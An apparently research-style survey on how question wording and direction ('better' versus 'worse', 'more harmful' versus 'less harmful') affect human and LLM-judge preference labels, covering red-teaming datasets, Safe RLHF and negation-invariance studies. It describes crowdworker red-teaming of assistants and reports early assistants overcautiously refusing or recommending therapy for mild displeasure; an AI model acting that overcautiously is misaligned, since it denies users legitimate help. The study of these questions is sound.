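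The clearly better response leads by 1 in strengths, and its weaknesses are milder by 1. Compatibility predicts no mismatch here, because the extra weight on strengths when choosing helps this response exactly as much as the extra weight on weaknesses does when rejecting. Accentuation predicts that 95% choose it and 88% keep it when asked to reject one. With noise, the figures are 88% and 80%. In both cases, flipping the "worse" labels would understate the lead. Su and Shenhav's sum of 106% suggests the same, though it averages over all kinds of pairs.

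The two poor responses have only weaknesses, and one's weaknesses are milder by 1. Flipped labels would overstate that response's lead under compatibility but understate it under accentuation or noise.

However, a sum below 100% for the poor pair would not prove compatibility, because mistakes could also produce it. Su and Shenhav's rejecters decided fastest when both candidates were undesirable, and people may make fewer mistakes on a question they find easier. If one chooser in ten answered backwards and no rejecter did, the sum would be 95% without any change in weights. The detailed response with an error is a better test, because occasional mistakes cannot make most choosers favor one response and most rejecters favor the other.

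## Do "more helpful" and "less harmful" questions rank responses the same way?

The two questions often rank responses differently, mainly because helpfulness and harm are different attributes. To find out whether asking for "more" or "less" also affects the ranking, a researcher has to vary the attribute and the direction of the question separately.

Suppose four groups each answer one question about the earlier pair, the lock-picking guide and the refusal. The invented percentages below are the share of each group that picks the guide.

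| Attribute | Asking for more | Asking for less | Sum for the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | "Which is more helpful?" 90% | "Which is less helpful?" 14% | 104% |
| Harmful | "Which is more harmful?" 90% | "Which is less harmful?" 15% | 105% |

The two questions in each row differ only in direction, so the 4 and 5 points by which the row totals exceed 100% are the choose-reject difference. Figures in the same column are for different attributes and need not match or add up to any particular total. "More helpful" and "less harmful" differ in both direction and attribute. The guide gets 90% on one and 15% on the other, a gap of 75 points, although reversing the direction changes either result by only about 5 points. Someone who had asked only those two questions could not tell how much of the gap came from the wording.

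Comparing answers to all four questions can also show what kind of wording causes mistakes. "Less helpful" and "more harmful" both ask for the response a developer would discard. If people make extra mistakes whenever they have to name that response, the guide's sum should be above 100% in the first row and below it in the second. If the word "less" confuses them, both sums should be above 100%, as they are here.

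### Anthropic's two datasets

The best-documented case is Anthropic's 2022 data, collected by Bai and colleagues. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at every turn. They picked the more helpful response in one set of conversations and the more harmful one in a separate set. Each conversation continued from the chosen response and typically produced about four comparisons. The harmfulness task is a form of "red teaming", which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

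Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe the second task in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They told 324 American crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly", though about 50 of them carried out some 80% of the attacks. Showing the crowdworkers two responses at each turn and keeping the worse one doubled the chances of catching harmful behaviour and produced labelled pairs for training. Ganguli and colleagues did not define "harmful" because they considered it complex and subjective.

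They then reversed the labels, trained a model to predict which response the workers had found *less* harmful, and called its output a harmlessness score. The workers were never asked which response was less harmful, so the score reflects how a separate group would have answered that question only if the two questions have complementary answers.

The assistants that Bai and colleagues first trained on this data overreacted to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they would recommend therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had emphasised harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little. A model could score well on harmlessness just by recognising and refusing harmful requests, which is easier to learn than being helpful.

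More data of the same kind would not have solved the problem. Because workers kept picking the worst response, the data showed models what to avoid but, after the first turn, never what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looked like. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that could explain why a request was harmful and try to talk the person out of it, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator". Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the overreaction. For future projects, Bai and colleagues recommended collecting harmlessness data in which people mostly pick the response that moves the conversation in a beneficial direction.

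### Wording and steering

Each pick both labelled a pair and decided what happened next, so following that recommendation would change the labelling and the steering together. The wording of the question can affect the label on a given pair, and steering affects which pairs the workers see later.

Steering alone can change how many conversations stay harmless, even if the labels on the opening pair are identical. Suppose each response has a 30% chance of being harmful, whatever came before. If workers always continue with the more harmful response, a turn is harmless only when both responses are, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. If they always continue with the less harmful one, a turn is harmful only when both responses are, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so 91% of turns are harmless. After three turns, 12% of conversations are still free of harm under the first rule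 and 75% under the second.

The failure that Bai and colleagues describe could therefore have happened even if people's answers to the "more harmful" and "less harmful" questions were always opposite. They attribute it to missing examples of good behaviour rather than to how people interpreted the question. To separate the two effects, a developer could keep asking which response is more harmful but continue the conversation with the other one. Comparing people's answers on opening turns would also work, because no earlier choice has influenced those turns.

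In early versions of their experiment, Bai and colleagues had workers pick the least harmful response while still trying to provoke harm. Some workers found this confusing, which often led to errors in the data. This is the closest published evidence comparing "more harmful" and "less harmful" questions, but it comes without counts, and the confusion arose because the question conflicted with the workers' goal. The noisy rejection hypothesis predicts more mistakes when people choose which response to discard, but these workers made mistakes when choosing which one to keep, so a question's difficulty seems to depend on what people are trying to do.

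In another result from the same project, reward models trained only on the helpfulness data did much worse than chance on the harmlessness data, and vice versa. This is probably because a model that rewards doing what the user asks will favour the harmful response when the user asks for something harmful. The result suggests that the two questions rank responses in opposite orders, but it can't isolate the effect of the questions because the two datasets also contain different conversations. *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of the data by Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), found that helpfulness conversations were about subjects such as cooking, history and holidays, while harmlessness conversations were about subjects such as digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. The only topic they shared was generic talk between people and the assistant.

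### What the workers took harm to mean

Chehbouni and colleagues also examined how the workers had interpreted harm. They sorted the red-teaming prompts into ten groups, including racist language, theft, violence, privacy, harmful pranks and irrelevant prompts. Some workers asked about violent crimes, while another asked what the model would write with alphabet soup. The comparisons from all these prompts carried equal weight in training, and no label recorded how severe the harm was.

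The auditors then read a tenth of the conversations that the dataset lists as the harmless choice, 4,200 in all. In 11.8%, the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. In 44.5%, it was harmless only because it had failed, for instance by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and had been chosen because the alternative was worse. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice".

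Workers had picked the more harmful of two responses, and the dataset lists the other one as chosen. No worker had called any of these chosen responses harmless. Steering probably made the problem worse, since each conversation had already followed the more harmful response at every earlier turn. Asking "which is less harmful?" would not have prevented the problem by itself, because workers forced to choose between two harmful responses would still have had to pick one.

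Anthropic's researchers also agreed with the workers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons from both datasets. Guessing would produce agreement half the time, so the two groups may well have had different ideas of what "helpful" and "harmful" mean.

### Two rankings of the same responses

No pair in the Anthropic data has both labels, so the data cannot show how often the two rankings conflict. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from a team at Peking University, has both labels for the same responses. The team gave red-teaming questions to Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and had about 70 crowdworkers judge its answers. The workers first marked each answer safe or unsafe by checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

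Workers ranked replies for safety under the instruction "The safer the reply, the higher it should be placed." A reply that offered advice, facts or moral guidance ranked above a bare refusal. For the helpfulness ranking, workers had to ignore safety, correctness, law and morality and judge only whether the reply gave the questioner what they wanted. A more detailed plan for a crime therefore counted as more helpful.

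These rankings are good for comparing attributes but poor for detecting an effect of question direction. The workers had to place every safe answer above every unsafe one, so for a pair with one of each, the earlier safety labels determined the order. Ranking a whole list also makes the same person decide what goes at the top and what goes at the bottom. "Safer" also names a positive attribute and avoids the word "less", so it may not be interchangeable with "less harmful".

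Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) built a training method on such rankings in *Safe RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In one of their examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The answer that complies is more helpful, and the one that refuses and mentions the legal risks is safer. They trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness labels and a separate "cost model" on the safety labels, storing the more harmful response as the winner. They had asked which response was safer and calculated harm from the answers, whereas Anthropic had asked which was more harmful and calculated harmlessness. Both conversions assume that if people pick one response as safer, they would pick the other as more harmful.

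The cost model gives each response a score C. It fits the pairwise labels with the Bradley-Terry formula, where the higher score now marks the more harmful response, and it fits the safe and unsafe labels with a second formula:

P(A is unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−C(A))

The second formula sets a zero point, so a positive harm score means a response is probably unsafe. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, B is less harmful, but the model still rates it 73% likely to be unsafe. Pairwise labels alone show only which response is less harmful, so harmful responses were listed as harmless in the Anthropic data. During training, the assistant maximises its average helpfulness score while keeping its average harm score below a set limit.

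Dai and colleagues also had workers give a single overall preference for responses from the first round of training. Workers agreed with one another on 61.65% of these judgments, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. This suggests that a single question leaves each worker to decide how to weigh helpfulness against risk. But asking separate questions may not always raise agreement. In BeaverTails, agreement on the separate rankings was 62.39% for helpfulness and 60.91% for harmlessness, about the same as Dai and colleagues got with one question.

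Before annotation began, Dai and colleagues learned from the annotation team that workers might struggle to judge helpfulness and safety independently, so they wrote guides with examples. A later dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), shows that the two can still overlap. When one user wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence, the response that explains how is labeled both less helpful and more harmful than one that warns against bribery and suggests a lawyer. When another user asks how to hack into a government database, both responses describe methods, and one is labeled more helpful and the other less harmful.

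The guidelines make some overlap inevitable. They count a refusal with safety advice as more helpful than a bare "Sorry, I can't help you", and the BeaverTails instructions also count it as safer. The PKU-SafeRLHF annotators could also draw on labels and analyses suggested by GPT-4, so the labels in that dataset are not purely human.

### How often the rankings conflict

In BeaverTails, the more helpful response is also the more harmful one in over half of the pairs, according to *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025). The figure applies to questions written to provoke harm, so it is weak evidence about everyday requests. HelpSteer rates responses on qualities such as correctness and coherence. In the same analysis, these qualities conflicted in more than 10% of the data, and the rate grew as the number of qualities rose from three to five.

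Some of the conflict in BeaverTails must be noise. If workers' errors are independent, agreement rates of 62% and 61% imply that each worker departs from the common view about 25% of the time on helpfulness and 27% on harmlessness. Even if the more helpful response were always the safer one, the two labels would then conflict whenever exactly one of them was wrong:

0.25 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.75 = 38%

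But this kind of noise only moves the conflict rate towards 50%, so it can't explain a rate above that. At least on these provocative questions, the more helpful response does seem to be the more harmful one in most pairs.

Two unrelated rankings disagree on half of all pairs, so a conflict rate near 50% would suggest that the rankings are unrelated. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) uses this benchmark to compare how two reward models order responses from a model trained for neither objective. For dialogue, the reward models agreed less often than chance, so improving on one objective usually meant losing on the other. For summaries of online posts, they agreed on close to 50% of pairs, and the objectives barely conflicted.

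Researchers still use the Peking University labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on Safe RLHF because that method offers no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet its safety limit. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses the two sets of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, and *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) applies the BeaverTails labels to the newer Qwen3 and Gemma3 models. Annotators for Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference, however, gave one overall preference rather than separate ones for helpfulness and harmlessness.

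### Clinicians' preferences and safety ratings

A single overall preference can be hard to interpret even when experts provide it. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied more than 26,000 comparisons of medical answers from 13 language models. Clinicians picked the better of two answers without knowing which models had written them. They also rated the answers from −2 to +2 on harmlessness, accuracy and other criteria. For 5,168 comparisons, the data were complete enough to check whether the clinician preferred the answer they had rated as safer.

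Elhassan and colleagues report that, depending on the criterion, 39.0% to 46.0% of preferences had "no positive safety signal", meaning the preferred answer scored no higher than the other. Most of these were ties, as the table shows.

| Criterion | Preferred answer scored higher | Tied | Preferred answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
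| Managing uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

When the two harmlessness scores differed, the preferred answer was the safer one 93% of the time, a much closer match than the study's title suggests. But in 19.8% of comparisons, the preferred answer had no advantage on any criterion, so something else must have determined the preference. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the preferences slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. The two sets overlap, since a medical answer that leaves out a warning is both less complete and less safe.

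The ties still make it hard to infer safety from a preference label, because two tied answers may both be safe or both be dangerous, and the label looks the same either way. If the clinicians had been forced to choose the less harmful answer, they would have had little basis for choosing in 42% of the pairs, at least on this five-point scale. They might have guessed or chosen the answer they liked better.

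The study does not test whether asking for the better answer or the worse one changes the ranking. "Which is better?" and a harmlessness rating differ in both the attribute judged and the format, and no clinician said which answer was worse or more harmful. The same clinicians gave both the preferences and the ratings, which may have made the two more consistent than if separate groups had given them.

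### When disagreement is useful

Helpfulness and harmlessness labels should disagree on some pairs. If they always agreed, there would be no reason to collect both. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a senator's home address. The response that supplies an address scores about 10 points higher on helpfulness and 45 points lower on harmlessness than the refusal, a trade-off that a single label would hide. In another example, a user wants help with a phishing website. Compared with a bare refusal, a refusal that offers legitimate guidance gains far more in helpfulness than it loses in harmlessness.

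The same work also identifies uninformative conflicts between responses of the same kind, such as two refusals. These conflicts may reflect little more than chance differences in scoring. Disagreement is therefore useful only when each label measures its attribute reliably, and with agreement rates near 60%, many labels will be unreliable.

If response A is labelled more helpful and response B less harmful, a developer who pools the two labels as votes on which response is "better" gives the model contradictory training signals. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) tested this with a method that trains an assistant directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. As conflict among the pooled labels grew, training on all of them made the results much worse, while filtering out the harmful examples kept performance steady. Separate reward and cost models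 avoid the contradiction, but the developer still has to decide how much harm to accept for a given gain in helpfulness.

*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* instead has the model write a third response that beats both originals on every attribute. A refusal that explains the danger and offers a safe alternative might do this. Bai and colleagues found that their data lacked this kind of response.

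A trade-off between helping and avoiding harm cannot explain a mismatch between answers to "more harmful" and "less harmful", because both questions concern the same attribute. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures this mismatch by randomly assigning people to one question or the other for identical pairs, when they are not trying to provoke harm and their choice does not affect the conversation.

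A good pair for such a test would be a response that opens with a stern warning and then gives precise dangerous instructions, and one that gives vaguer instructions and no warning. People looking for the more harmful response might focus on the precise instructions, while people looking for the less harmful one might focus on the warning. If 60% of the first group and 55% of the second picked the response with the warning, the two percentages would add up to 115%. The difference between helpfulness and harm could not explain the excess over 100%, because both groups were judging harm.

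## Do language models reverse their verdict when asked which response is worse?

Language models do not reliably reverse their verdict when asked which response is worse. Models from 2024 and earlier often failed to do so, and nobody appears to have published a full test of the strongest models of 2026. Many of the failures seem to come from a general difficulty with reversed questions. The studies so far cannot show whether models also weigh strengths and weaknesses differently when picking the worse response than when picking the better one, as Shafir thought people do.

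An LLM judge is a language model that compares or rates responses in place of a person. A researcher can ask the same judge both questions about the same pair, as often as needed, and if each question is asked in a separate conversation, the judge has no first answer to match. People are harder to test this way. Downs and Shafir's students apparently made their answers consistent when they saw both questions on one page.

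### Negation invariance

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, tested ten models in this way. They showed each model a source text and two summaries, labelled A and B, and asked "Which summary candidate has better coherence?" A second prompt left everything in place but changed "better" to "worse". Both prompts told the model to answer only with A or B. If the model answers A to one and B to the other, it has reversed its verdict, and its negation invariance is the share of cases in which it does so:

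negation invariance = ordered pairs with opposite picks / all ordered pairs

"Ordered" means each pair counts twice, once with each summary listed first. A model that answers at random scores 50%, and one that always gives the same letter to both questions scores 0%.

Two other tasks used different wording. In one, the model picked which of two documents was "more relevant" or "less relevant" to a search query. In the other, it answered yes or no to whether one event in a story happened "later" or "earlier" than another.

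| Model | Coherence | Relevance | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.9% | 79.1% | 63.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.1% | 39.4% | 73.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 84.0% | 76.9% | 54.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.8% | 83.4% | 81.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.2% | 88.2% | 66.9% |
| Deepseek-chat-v2 | 84.9% | 89.2% | 91.1% |
| Average of all ten models | 71% | 78% | 72% |

These models are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The scores also vary a good deal by task. Llama-3-8B did no better than chance on coherence but reversed four in five of its relevance verdicts, so it could evidently handle some reversed questions. A high score doesn't mean that a model judges well. Llama-2-13B reversed 84% of its coherence verdicts, but those verdicts agreed with human annotators only 58% of the time.

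Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering did not generally help. The average fell from 71% to 64% on coherence and from 78% to 73% on relevance, but rose from 72% to 76% on the order of events. Liu and colleagues suspect that written reasoning makes a model's standard vary from one comparison to the next. Today's reasoning models have had much more training in reasoning this way, so the result may not apply to them.

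Training on reversed questions helped. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on human comparisons of summaries, after using an estimated ranking to remove contradictions. This raised its agreement with human labels from 64.3% to 70.1% and made its picks depend much less on which summary came first. But its negation invariance fell from 63.8% to 60.8%, so learning which summaries people prefer did not teach it to answer the opposite question. A second version, trained on the same comparisons plus reversed ones, reached a negation invariance of 87.9% and agreed with human labels almost as often as the first.

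Liu and colleagues created those extra comparisons by flipping the "better" labels, without asking annotators which summary was worse. The model is therefore trained on the assumption that the worse summary is always the one not chosen as better. If people give more weight to faults when asked for the worse summary, a judge trained this way will not learn to do the same.

### Why a low score is not a Shafir effect

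A model can fail to reverse its verdict for several reasons, and the score counts them all the same way. Suppose a judge compares responses X and Y under both questions, first with X listed as A and then with Y listed as A. The table shows its answers in that order, and the last column gives X's choose-plus-reject sum across the two orders.

| Judge's behaviour | "Better" | "Worse" | Negation invariance | Sum for X |
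|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers X and reverses correctly | A, B | B, A | 100% | 100% |
| Prefers X and ignores the word "worse" | A, B | A, B | 0% | 200% |
| Always answers A | A, A | A, A | 0% | 100% |
| Prefers X, but always answers A to "worse" | A, B | A, A | 50% | 150% |
| Always favours whichever response comes first | A, A | B, B | 100% | 100% |

Position bias can therefore produce any score from 0% to 100%. Llama-3-8B might have scored 48.9% on coherence by answering at random, by treating "worse" as "better" about half the time, or by answering one question sensibly and always giving the same letter for the other.

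On a single pair, a judge with the weights Shafir proposed can give the same answers as a judge that ignores the word "worse". It could pick a detailed response with an error as better for its detail and as worse for its error. A suitable set of pairs can separate the two judges. If one response is better in every way, a judge that ignores "worse" still names it as the worse one, while a judge that only changes its weights does not. Pairs whose enriched response is the less popular one also help, because misreading raises the sum for the judge's favourite, whereas compatibility raises it for the enriched response.

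Decoding noise also lowers the score. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models which of two good responses was better, 50 times for each of 29 pairs. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts departed from the majority. Suppose a judge reads both questions correctly but departs from its usual verdict that often. Its two answers will mirror each other when both are typical or both are not:

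0.864 × 0.864 + 0.136 × 0.136 = 76%

A judge that understands "worse" perfectly well could therefore score about 76%. The figure for these models would be somewhat higher, because most of their inconsistency came from a minority of pairs. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the responses, so position rather than chance may have caused some of the flips.

Newer models can still be sensitive to position. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Feng, Wang and colleagues had judges compare answers in both orders. When all the answers came from the same model and were close in quality, even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on nearly a quarter of the pairs. Developers often use judges for this kind of comparison, in which a small change in weights would also be most likely to change the winner.

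To separate these causes, a researcher must ask both questions in both orders and repeat every prompt. The repeats measure noise, and the swapped orders measure position bias. Pairs in which one response is clearly better show how often the judge misreads "worse". If the rates at which a response is chosen and rejected still add up to more than 100% for enriched responses, but not for merely better ones, that would be evidence of a difference in weighting between the two questions. Liu and colleagues had models answer both questions in both orders, but they published only separate averages for order and reversal.

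### Asking a judge for the worse response

The closest test on AI responses found that judges were more accurate when asked which response was worse. Song, Zheng and Luo (2025), in *GRP*, used 350 pairs in which one answer was objectively better. They asked three leading judge models of 2024 to pick the better answer, then changed "better" to "worse" and treated the answer the judge didn't pick as the winner. A pair counted as correct only if the judge got the right result with the two answers shown in either order.

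| Judge | Asked for the better | Asked for the worse | Net gain in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 66.2% | about 16 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.1% | 59.4% | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 66.0% | 21 |

The judges therefore answered the two questions inconsistently on at least 8 to 21 pairs, depending on the judge. The number is probably higher, because pairs that went from wrong to right can offset pairs that went from right to wrong. Song and colleagues do not report how many pairs changed in each direction, so it's hard to judge how much of any one gain is chance. But all three judges also improved on a second set of 270 pairs, by 0.7 to 6 points, and gained 4 to 5 points with a shorter prompt.

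This is the opposite of what noisy rejection predicts. Song and colleagues suggest that finding one clear error may be easier than showing that an answer is better overall, and that models trained to be agreeable may be too ready to endorse a weak answer. They report the largest gains on mathematics and reasoning, where errors are easiest to verify, but GPT-4o gained most on knowledge questions and did slightly worse on mathematics.

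The layout of the prompt could also explain the gain. The first of the two verdicts listed always named assistant A. A judge that favoured the first response and the first verdict listed would therefore have two reasons to pick A when asked which response was better. When it was asked which was worse, the first verdict was a win for B, so the two tendencies would work against each other. The judges did tend to be more consistent across the two response orders when asked for the worse answer, which fits this explanation. Listing the verdicts in random order would show how much of the gain comes from the word itself.

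### Rewording without reversing

*JudgeSense*, a benchmark from 2026, measures how far a judge's verdict depends on wording when the direction of the question stays the same. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two differently worded instructions. They also repeated each instruction unchanged, to see how often a judge disagreed with itself anyway:

cost of rewording = agreement between wordings − agreement between repeats

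On average, rewording lowered agreement by 4.5 percentage points when judges picked the better of two responses and by 3.4 points when they picked the more relevant passage. The drop was 5.7 points when they judged whether a statement was factual and 18.1 points when they rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. The coherence effect shrank by more than half when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the scale to high or low. When they also accounted for the tendency of models from the same company to behave alike, only the factuality and coherence effects were clearly larger than 2 points, the smallest change they considered meaningful.

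These figures are a baseline for a test of reversal. With random sampling switched off, several recent judges almost always repeated their verdicts. Gemini 3.7 Flash made the same pick between two responses 98.8% of the time when the prompt was identical and 96.9% when the wording changed. If a judge like that picked the other response only 85% of the time when asked which was worse, noise or ordinary rewording would be unlikely to explain the other 15%.

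An earlier version of the benchmark included a reversed question, which spoiled the results. Most factuality prompts asked whether a statement was accurate, but one asked whether it contained errors and told the judge to answer NO if the statement was accurate. A judge assessing a true statement should therefore have answered YES to the usual prompts and NO to the reversed one. The scoring compared the words directly, so it counted a judge that gave these correct answers as contradicting itself. The apparent rate of contradiction was almost the same for every judge, which showed that the benchmark was at fault. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version, and all twenty instructions in the new one are worded in the same direction.

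The team wrote software to convert the reversed answers before comparing them, which would have fixed the scoring. They still left reversed questions out because "handling a polarity flip is a comprehension task", and they wanted to know whether equivalent wordings produce the same verdict. That distinction is sensible for factual statements, where a judge that reads both questions correctly has little reason to change its verdict. But when a judge compares two responses with mixed merits, it could read "worse" correctly and still give an error more weight than it would if asked which response is better.

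### Picking out the wrong answers

Models also contradict themselves on questions with a single right answer, where they don't have to weigh one response's merits against another's. *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (Ahn and Yin, 2025) gave six models questions with four or five possible answers and asked for the correct ones, then separately for the incorrect ones. In one example, GPT-4 correctly chose 9 as the largest whole number n for which 101 × n² is at most 10,000. When asked for the incorrect options, it listed 9 again, along with 10 and 11.

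The score compares the options a model labels correct with those it leaves off its list of incorrect ones. It runs from 0% for a perfect match to 100% for no overlap. Averaged over three sets of questions, GPT-4 scored 40%, Llama-3.3-70B 73% and Llama-3-8B 80%. These figures partly reflect incomplete lists. A model that picks the right option out of five but lists only one of the four wrong ones scores 60% without mislabeling any option. This can't happen when the model must pick one of two options.

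Noise explains little of this. Over five runs, GPT-4's score on one set of mathematics questions varied by only about 0.3 points. Reminding the model that the incorrect options are those other than the correct ones reduced the mismatch, which suggests that misreading caused part of it. Models with higher scores also tended to make more errors on a separate test of negation (a correlation of 0.67), but this is weak evidence because only six models were compared.

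The answers a prompt permits also affect the verdict. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reports how well models' verdicts matched the known answers when the usual labels were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.479 when "No" meant correct and 0.754 when "0" meant correct. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.802 and 0.838, respectively. The smaller model seems to have had trouble giving "No" as a favourable verdict. A pairwise prompt that asks for A or B avoids that problem but is still open to position bias.

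More recent judges also have trouble with negation, at least when judging images. *NegT2IBench* (2026) asked models whether an image met a requirement, phrasing the question in both a positive and a negated form. A judge that reads the negation should change its answer every time. Qwen3-VL-32B did so for 77.5% of the requirements, and the smaller, older Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 40.7%. These percentages measure much the same thing as negation invariance and leave the same ambiguity about the cause. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reduces that ambiguity by recording separately whether a model repeated its original answer and whether the new answer was a sensible kind of answer to the negated question.

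### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, ran a larger test of reversal, though without pairs of responses. They gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, such as whether a poor repairman should rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. Each model had to agree or disagree with the proposal that he should, and separately with the proposal that he should not.

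If p₀ is the share of answers agreeing with "should" and p₁ the share agreeing with "should not", consistent answers give

p₀ + p₁ − 1 = 0

This measure is read like the choose-plus-reject sum, except that its baseline is 0 instead of 100%. Four small models with 1 to 4 billion parameters averaged −0.54. They agreed with "should" about 24% of the time and with "should not" about 23% of the time, so they mostly rejected both statements. American commercial models averaged −0.08 and Chinese ones averaged +0.16.

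A figure near zero can result from large contradictions that cancel out. In the robbery dilemma, 40% of the American models' answers agreed that the man should rob the store, but 98% disagreed that he should not, so the negative wording raised apparent support for the robbery. In the medical dilemmas, negative wording lowered the commercial models' apparent support for the action from 41% to 7%.

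Someone can disagree with both proposals without contradiction if they think an action is allowed but not required. Elkins and Chun had two people classify 198 responses to check for this view, and they found it in only one response. The agree-or-disagree answers also often did not match what the models had written. Of 102 responses that counted as supporting the action, 39 did not really support it. In 13% of all the classified responses, the written reasoning contradicted the model's decision. The prompt may have contributed by requiring the decision before the reasoning.

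Models that reason before answering may be more consistent. Grok 4.1 with reasoning shifted less than half as much across four wordings of each proposal as Grok 4.1 without it, though two of those wordings changed more than the word "not". This result comes from only one pair of models and fits poorly with the older finding that written reasoning did not help. Turning off random sampling did not reduce the shifts, so they were not just decoding noise.

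### The custody problem on GPT-3.5

At least one team has tested a language model on Shafir's custody problem. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) ran studies from the project by Klein and colleagues on GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each. The model favoured the enriched parent more when awarding custody than when denying it. The effect was very large (d = 2.11), compared with about 0.4 for Shafir's students and −0.13 for the people Klein and colleagues tested.

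The effect is suspiciously large. Its 95% confidence interval, 1.56 to 2.67, is very wide for so many runs, probably because nearly all the runs in at least one group gave the same answer. A model that overlooked "deny" and named its preferred parent both times would produce a huge effect. So would a model that usually answered "B", if the enriched parent was always listed second.

The order of the options certainly could dominate GPT-3.5's answers. When Park and colleagues asked about its politics, it picked a conservative answer in 99.6% of runs with the options in one order and a liberal answer in 99.3% with the order reversed. They did not report a comparable check for the custody problem. The custody result shows that GPT-3.5's answers to the two questions were far from complementary, but it is very weak evidence that the model weighed the parents' features as Shafir proposed. Nobody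 appears to have published results for Shafir's problems on a model from 2025 or 2026.

### Could a model be remembering the experiment?

Shafir's paper was published in 1993, and several replications include its custody problem, so a language model may well have seen both the problem and its result in training. It could then give the expected answer without weighing the options.

GPT-3.5 could have remembered the custody problem in particular, but its other results do not suggest that it was generally reciting psychology papers. Eight of the fourteen studies could be analysed, because in the other six it gave almost the same answer every time. It reproduced the original finding in only three of the eight. In another, on whether people feel that being unprepared tempts fate, it showed a large effect in the opposite direction.

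If an effect appears with a known problem's published text but vanishes when the details are changed and the structure is kept, the model was probably relying on memory. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) ran this check on a classic problem in which people usually take the certain option when outcomes are described as gains but take more risks when they are described as losses. The model it tested, Jev, did not reproduce that pattern in its choices. It took the certain option almost every time in the original problem and in all 1,000 runs of the edited one. However, the probabilities it gave for each option changed strongly with the wording, an effect that its choices alone would not have shown.

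Other models' choices change when options are described as losses instead of gains. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found that six models took the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording than under gain wording. The difference was 19 points among students who had read little or no extra information about the options. Such large effects make it plausible that asking which response is "better" or "worse" could also change a model's choices, but gain-loss wording is a different manipulation, so these results don't show which way the choices would shift.

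A model might also learn the habit behind Shafir's effect without having memorized any experiment. People who call something worse usually go on to describe its faults, so a model trained on their writing could give faults more weight after that word. The effect would then appear on new pairs of responses as well as on famous problems, and it would matter to anyone using the model as a judge. A researcher could test for it by writing new pairs and recording the probability the judge gives to A and to B when asked which is better and when asked which is worse. A slight change in how much weight faults receive would shift those probabilities on many pairs, even where the judge's pick stayed the same.

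## What does the difference do to a reward model, and how can it be measured?

When a developer flips "worse" labels and mixes them with "better" labels, the reward model learns an average of the two sets of answers. If people judge by one standard but answer less decisively when rejecting, the average still ranks the right response higher but understates how strongly people prefer it. If they weigh strengths and weaknesses differently when rejecting than when choosing, which response ranks higher can depend on the proportions of the mix. Nobody appears to have measured which of these happens with AI responses, but an experiment with a few thousand judgements could do so.

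### Pooling the two kinds of label

Let C be the share of choosers who pick response A as better and R the share of rejecters who pick it as worse, both written as fractions. After flipping, A wins 1 − R of the "worse" labels. If a fraction w of all labels comes from the "better" question, A's share of wins in the pooled data is

P = w × C + (1 − w) × (1 − R)

For a single pair, the Bradley-Terry score gap that best fits these labels is the log-odds of P:

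r(A) − r(B) = log(P / (1 − P))

The same averaging happens when developers combine several LLM judges. *Who can we trust?* (2026) points out that fitting one Bradley-Terry model to all the judges' probabilities is equivalent to averaging those probabilities first.

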